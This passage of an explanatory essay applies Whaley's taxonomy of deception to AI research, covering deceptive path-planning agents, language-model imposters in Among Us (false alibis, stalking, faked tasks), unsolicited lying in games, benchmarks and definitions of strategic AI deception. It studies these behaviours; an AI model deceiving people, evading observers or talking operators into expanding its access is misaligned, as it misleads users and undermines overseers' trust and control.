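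Other recent work changes what the observer can do. In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025), the observer can both watch the agent and interfere with its surroundings. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (2025) models a contest against an observer with limited attention.

Whaley's theory now has little influence on this research. Cao and colleagues cite Whaley and Bell only for the division into simulation and dissimulation, and *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), which presents a method for planning routes for several agents at once, uses the terms "exaggeration" and "ambiguity". One reason may be that an agent moving in full view has few methods available. It cannot mask itself, but it can confuse the observer, which is close to dazzling, or move as if it were going somewhere else, which is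 close to mimicking.

Masking becomes possible again when the observer sees only part of the map, as in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026). In one test, an agent that first headed for a false goal left the observer nearly 100 per cent confident in the wrong destination for part of the journey. In another, a hostile observer watched only one region. The decoy agent crossed that region and misled the observer, but the supposedly ambiguous agent did better by going around it, so the observer never saw it.

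## What does the classification reveal about deception by AI models?

Agents in planning research can deceive only by how they move. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can also talk. Each agent controls a character in the video game Minecraft and runs on a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. The researchers labeled each kind of deceptive act with one of Whaley's six methods, so their data can show how often the models used each one.

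### A hidden-role game

The agents play a version of *Among Us*. Two of the eight players are secretly imposters and the rest are crewmates. Crewmates walk around a map of rooms doing short tasks, while imposters try to kill them when nobody is watching. When someone reports a body or presses an emergency button, all the players meet, talk and vote on whom to eject. The imposters win if the living crewmates no longer outnumber them or if the game reaches 200 steps. The crewmates win by ejecting both imposters or by finishing all their tasks.

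Two co-authors, who had also built the game, separately read the logs of 48 games and listed the imposters' deceptive acts. They merged their lists into 23 kinds of act. Eleven are physical, such as stalking a crewmate or pretending to do a task, and twelve are verbal, such as giving a false alibi. Each act has a label from Whaley and one or two from Whiten and Byrne's classification of deception among primates. The verbal acts also have a label from Buller and Burgoon's interpersonal deception theory, which divides misleading speech into falsification, concealment and equivocation (deliberate vagueness). For example, a false alibi is labelled "inventing" under Whaley's classification, "false image" under Whiten and Byrne's, and "falsification" under Buller and Burgoon's.

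A language model then labelled the acts in all the games that Ahn and colleagues analysed. The introduction and appendix of their paper give the model's agreement with the human labels as a Cohen's kappa of 0.709. Kappa allows for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The two human annotators reached a kappa of 0.792 with each other, so the model came fairly close. Another section gives 0.709 as Spearman's rho, a rank correlation, but the appendix reports a rho of 0.713.

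These figures measure agreement about which acts occurred. Ahn and colleagues did not test whether independent judges would give the acts the same Whaley labels. The National Research Council had raised that doubt about Whaley's sorting of magic tricks. Ahn and colleagues asked a doctoral student from outside the project to make a separate list of acts from five games. Of the project's 23 kinds of act, eight had an exact counterpart on the student's list, eleven overlapped with something on it, and four rare ones were missing. This supports the project's list of acts, but it does not test the Whaley labels, because the student did not use them.

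### How often did the models use each method?

Ahn and colleagues count each kind of act in their first experiment, which had 192 games, but don't add up the counts by Whaley's method. Doing so gives these totals:

| Method | Acts | Share | Most common act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing | 4,124 | 37% | Accusing an innocent player |
| Repackaging | 2,256 | 20% | Pretending to do a task |
| Mimicking | 2,177 | 19% | Stalking a crewmate |
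| Masking | 2,059 | 18% | Wandering about to blend in |
| Dazzling | 306 | 3% | Vague or noncommittal talk |
| Decoying | 261 | 2% | Leaving a body unreported |

Showing the false (inventing, mimicking and decoying) makes up about 59 per cent of the 11,183 acts, but this figure depends heavily on how stalking is labelled. The appendix illustrates both repackaging and mimicking with examples of stalking, in which the imposter follows a crewmate while seeming to be there by coincidence. If the 1,803 cases of stalking counted as repackaging, the share of showing would fall to 43 per cent.

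Classifying pretended tasks differently could change the result in the other direction. Ahn and colleagues label pretending to do a task as repackaging, because the false work disguises an intention to kill. But the imposter is also putting on a display, and the paper places this act in a group that "mimics ordinary crewmate behavior". If all 2,194 cases counted as mimicking, showing would rise to 78 per cent. Whether the models mostly hide or mostly show can therefore depend on how the same acts are classified. Bell and Whaley had the same trouble classifying the Q-ship.

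Other labels are doubtful too. Walking past a body without reporting it is labelled decoying, but masking fits better because the imposter is hiding something and offers no alternative to look at. The appendix also gives framing another player as an example of decoying, yet the 1,610 accusations against innocent players count as inventing. Counting them as decoying instead would raise that category from 261 acts to 1,871, nearly as many as masking.

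Whaley's labels add no information about verbal acts. Every verbal act that Ahn and colleagues call falsification is also labeled inventing, every equivocation is labeled repackaging, and every concealment is labeled dazzling. His classification adds information only about physical acts, where most of the doubtful labels also occur.

Results about speech also vary between studies. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 text-only games of *Among Us* and found that imposters mostly equivocated and rarely told outright lies. In Ahn and colleagues' games, equivocation made up only 0.6 per cent of all acts. Ahn and colleagues suggest that imposters who can act as well as speak have less need to hedge. Part of the gap comes from labelling, since they class hedged speech as concealment while Milkowski and Weninger class it as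 equivocation. But even if hedged speech were counted as equivocation, the category would make up only 8 per cent of verbal acts in Ahn and colleagues' games. Their instructions probably matter more, because in half of their 192 games they told imposters to give specific alibis and used a vague one as an example of what to avoid. The two studies also used different models.

### Which deceptions went with winning?

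In the first experiment, Ahn and colleagues used two models, with all the players in a game running on the same one. They varied the software around the model, such as its memory and planning. Imposters won 87 of the 192 games. Killing after a check for witnesses (+0.434) and fleeing after a kill (+0.414) correlated most with winning. Among verbal acts, turning a player's own words against that player had the highest correlation (+0.210). Ahn and colleagues conclude that physical deception contributed more to winning than talk did.

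Imposters win mainly by killing, and the two leading acts, both forms of masking, occur only when there is a kill. Counting these acts is therefore partly a way of counting kills, which is a simpler explanation for the result than that hiding works best. Before every attempted kill, the software also automatically turns the character around, asks the model whether it can see a witness, and postpones the attack if it says yes. The high correlation therefore doesn't show that the model thought of checking.

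Detection also decided few of the games. The crewmates won only seven games by voting out both imposters and 98 by finishing their tasks. An imposter could therefore stay hidden and still lose by killing too slowly. This seems to have happened when Ahn and colleagues made GPT-5-mini reason for longer before acting. The model kept putting off kills until there were no witnesses, and its win rate as imposter fell from 58 to 21 per cent over 24 games.

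Ahn and colleagues found further evidence of this when they trained a small model on the moves of crewmates who had won. The training mostly made the model better at finishing tasks. Its win rate against one stronger imposter model rose from 13 to 50 per cent, but the share of imposters it helped eject stayed at 19 per cent.

The second experiment compared 12 models over 1,152 games, with each model playing imposter against every model as crewmates. The models' win rates as imposter ranged from 36.5 to 70.8 per cent. Ahn and colleagues then labelled the games of the three best and three worst imposters. The two groups differed most clearly in how often they pretended to do tasks. The best three did this 12.6 times per game on average and the worst three 1.9 times. Across the six models, the frequency of pretending correlated with win rate at +0.72.

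This is weak evidence. With only six models, chance would produce a correlation that large about one time in ten, and Ahn and colleagues looked at 23 acts, which makes a chance finding more likely. Choosing models from the two extremes also tends to inflate a correlation. Kimi-K2.5, the second-best imposter, faked tasks only 3.8 times per game and relied more on false accusations. Within individual games, the correlation between faked work and winning was −0.070 in the first experiment and +0.169 in the second. The planning instructions recommend faked work to imposters as "a core blending tactic", so models that use it often may simply be better at following instructions.

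Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of the acts they label as deception, such as faking work, may just be good play. They also point out that the game assigns the deceptive role. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether a model would deceive anyone without that role. When they gave the 12 models a separate test of honesty under pressure, the scores had no clear relation to success as an imposter (a correlation of −0.16).

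Imposters limited to a first-person view made no kills in ten games, so in the main experiments the software also gave every agent the other players' current or last known locations.

### Classifications with other roots

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies AI deception without starting from Whaley's methods. It takes three mechanisms from philosophical work on lying: fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion, which means misleading someone with true statements. For example, a model might cite the one favourable trial of a drug and leave out four unfavourable ones. This doesn't fit a single category in Whaley's scheme. The omission is masking, but the favourable trial could be a decoy, or it could repackage a bad drug as a good one.

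The three mechanisms are easier to apply to text than Whaley's six methods, because a judge can begin by asking whether a statement is false. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues reviewed test fabrication, but nine test omission and only three touch on pragmatic distortion. In Whaley's terms, researchers test for showing the false far more often than for hiding the real. But Shi and colleagues designed their scheme for text, and it doesn't distinguish between physical acts such as stalking and fleeing.

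*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, starts from research on animal signals. It sorts deception by whether it occurs in a system's outward behaviour, in its internal processes, or in the way it exploits its goals and surroundings. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses theories of fraud to sort the conditions that may lead an AI agent to deceive: pressure, incentive, opportunity and conflict between goals. The study tested nine models on 1,532 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether such a condition was present. In long tasks, adding one raised the average rate of deception by about 56 percentage points. Whaley's six methods describe how a deceiver misleads someone, not what leads it to try, so they can't be used to predict when it will.

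Whaley's 1969 list of five misjudgements that deception can cause fits one recent experiment better than his six later methods do. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) studies language-model agents that announce their next moves in a sustainability game where they can attack each other. It separates three kinds of false announcement. An agent that bluffs threatens an attack and doesn't make it, one that uses diversion names one target and attacks another, and one that backstabs promises peace and then attacks. A backstab makes the target misjudge whether an attack is coming, and a diversion makes it misjudge where. Both misjudgements are on Whaley's list. When the rules allowed lying, the share of diversions rose from 17 to 34 per cent, while bluffing rose less.

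### Does deception by an AI model require intention?

Even when the rules did not permit lying, the agents in that experiment broke 44 per cent of their announcements in ways that met the study's definition of a lie. But an agent that announces one move and makes another may have changed its plan. Whaley's definition of deception in *Stratagem* requires an intention to mislead, so a change of plan does not qualify.

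Some AI researchers keep the requirement that deception be intentional. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as "a deliberate attempt" to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. Many others leave intention out, because it is unclear whether AI models have intentions. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, note that researchers who study animals face the same problem, and they borrow a definition from that field. Under this definition, output is deceptive if it misrepresents something the model has information about, and if a trusting recipient who acted on it would help the model achieve its goal. Bell and Whaley had similarly widened their own definition to include chameleons.

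There is also a practical argument for looking only at behaviour. Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* quotes the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who writes that a system able to talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Someone protecting those operators can measure the false beliefs a system causes without first settling whether it has a mind.

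Thormann agrees about the danger but argues that behavioural definitions cannot reliably separate deception from error. Suppose a model learns from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists, when there is none. When a user asks about it, the model says that it exists and links to a forum post, so the user comes to believe something false. If the model's goal is to please users, a convincing answer also serves that goal. Two recent behavioural definitions would therefore count the answer as deception, although the model has only repeated what it "believed". Thormann notes that neither was proposed as a complete definition of strategic deception.

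Thormann's alternative uses simplified versions of belief and desire. A system has them if two kinds of internal state jointly produce its behaviour, so that changing either one changes what the system does, and if that behaviour tends to bring about what the system "desires" when its "belief" is true. Unlike a table, a thermostat qualifies, because it acts on both a measured and a target temperature. A system deceives strategically if it causes another party to hold a false belief, represents that belief as false, and acts as it does because it "desires" the other party to hold the belief and "believes" that its behaviour will produce it. The model in the emoji example does not meet this definition. Unlike Whaley's definition, Thormann's covers only successful deception, and he treats failures as attempted deception.

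Researchers can answer part of this objection with careful experiments, without looking inside the model. Xu and colleagues gave the agent the relevant facts first. If a tool reports that a file doesn't exist and the agent then claims to have downloaded it, ignorance can't explain the false claim, though carelessness might. Taylor and Bergen had 18 models play simple games in which the model chose a move and then sent the other player a message about it. In some versions, lying could not benefit the model because all the rewards were zero or the other player had already moved. The models generally misstated their moves more often when doing so could help them, a pattern that random error would not produce.

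Thormann would accept such flexibility as evidence of the states he describes. The remaining disagreement is about skilled deceivers, whose behaviour may look exactly like honesty. He proposes testing these models by looking for an internal signal that represents a listener acquiring a false belief, then disrupting it to see whether the model becomes worse at deceiving. He says existing studies have found signals for truth and for other people's beliefs, but have not yet shown that these signals cause deception in the way his definition requires.

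Ahn and colleagues' labels have a related weakness. The labelling model recognises physical deception by reading private notes that accompany each action, such as "I am stalking [player's name] to set up a kill". For stalking and fleeing, the software inserts a fixed sentence whichever model is playing, so the programmers, rather than the models, wrote some of the evidence of intention.

The models' own plans are better evidence. In one game, after the players ejected an innocent crewmate at a meeting, both imposters stopped killing for eight steps. One of their plans read "killing now risks losing game". They kept pretending to work and watching for an opportunity, then killed again, and at the next meeting the players ejected the crewmate who had reported the body. The plan matches the delay, though a written plan may not reflect what produced the behaviour. In another game, a weaker model,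 Qwen3.5-9B, showed no such control and announced "I am the Imposter" to the meeting while correcting a player who thought it was dead.
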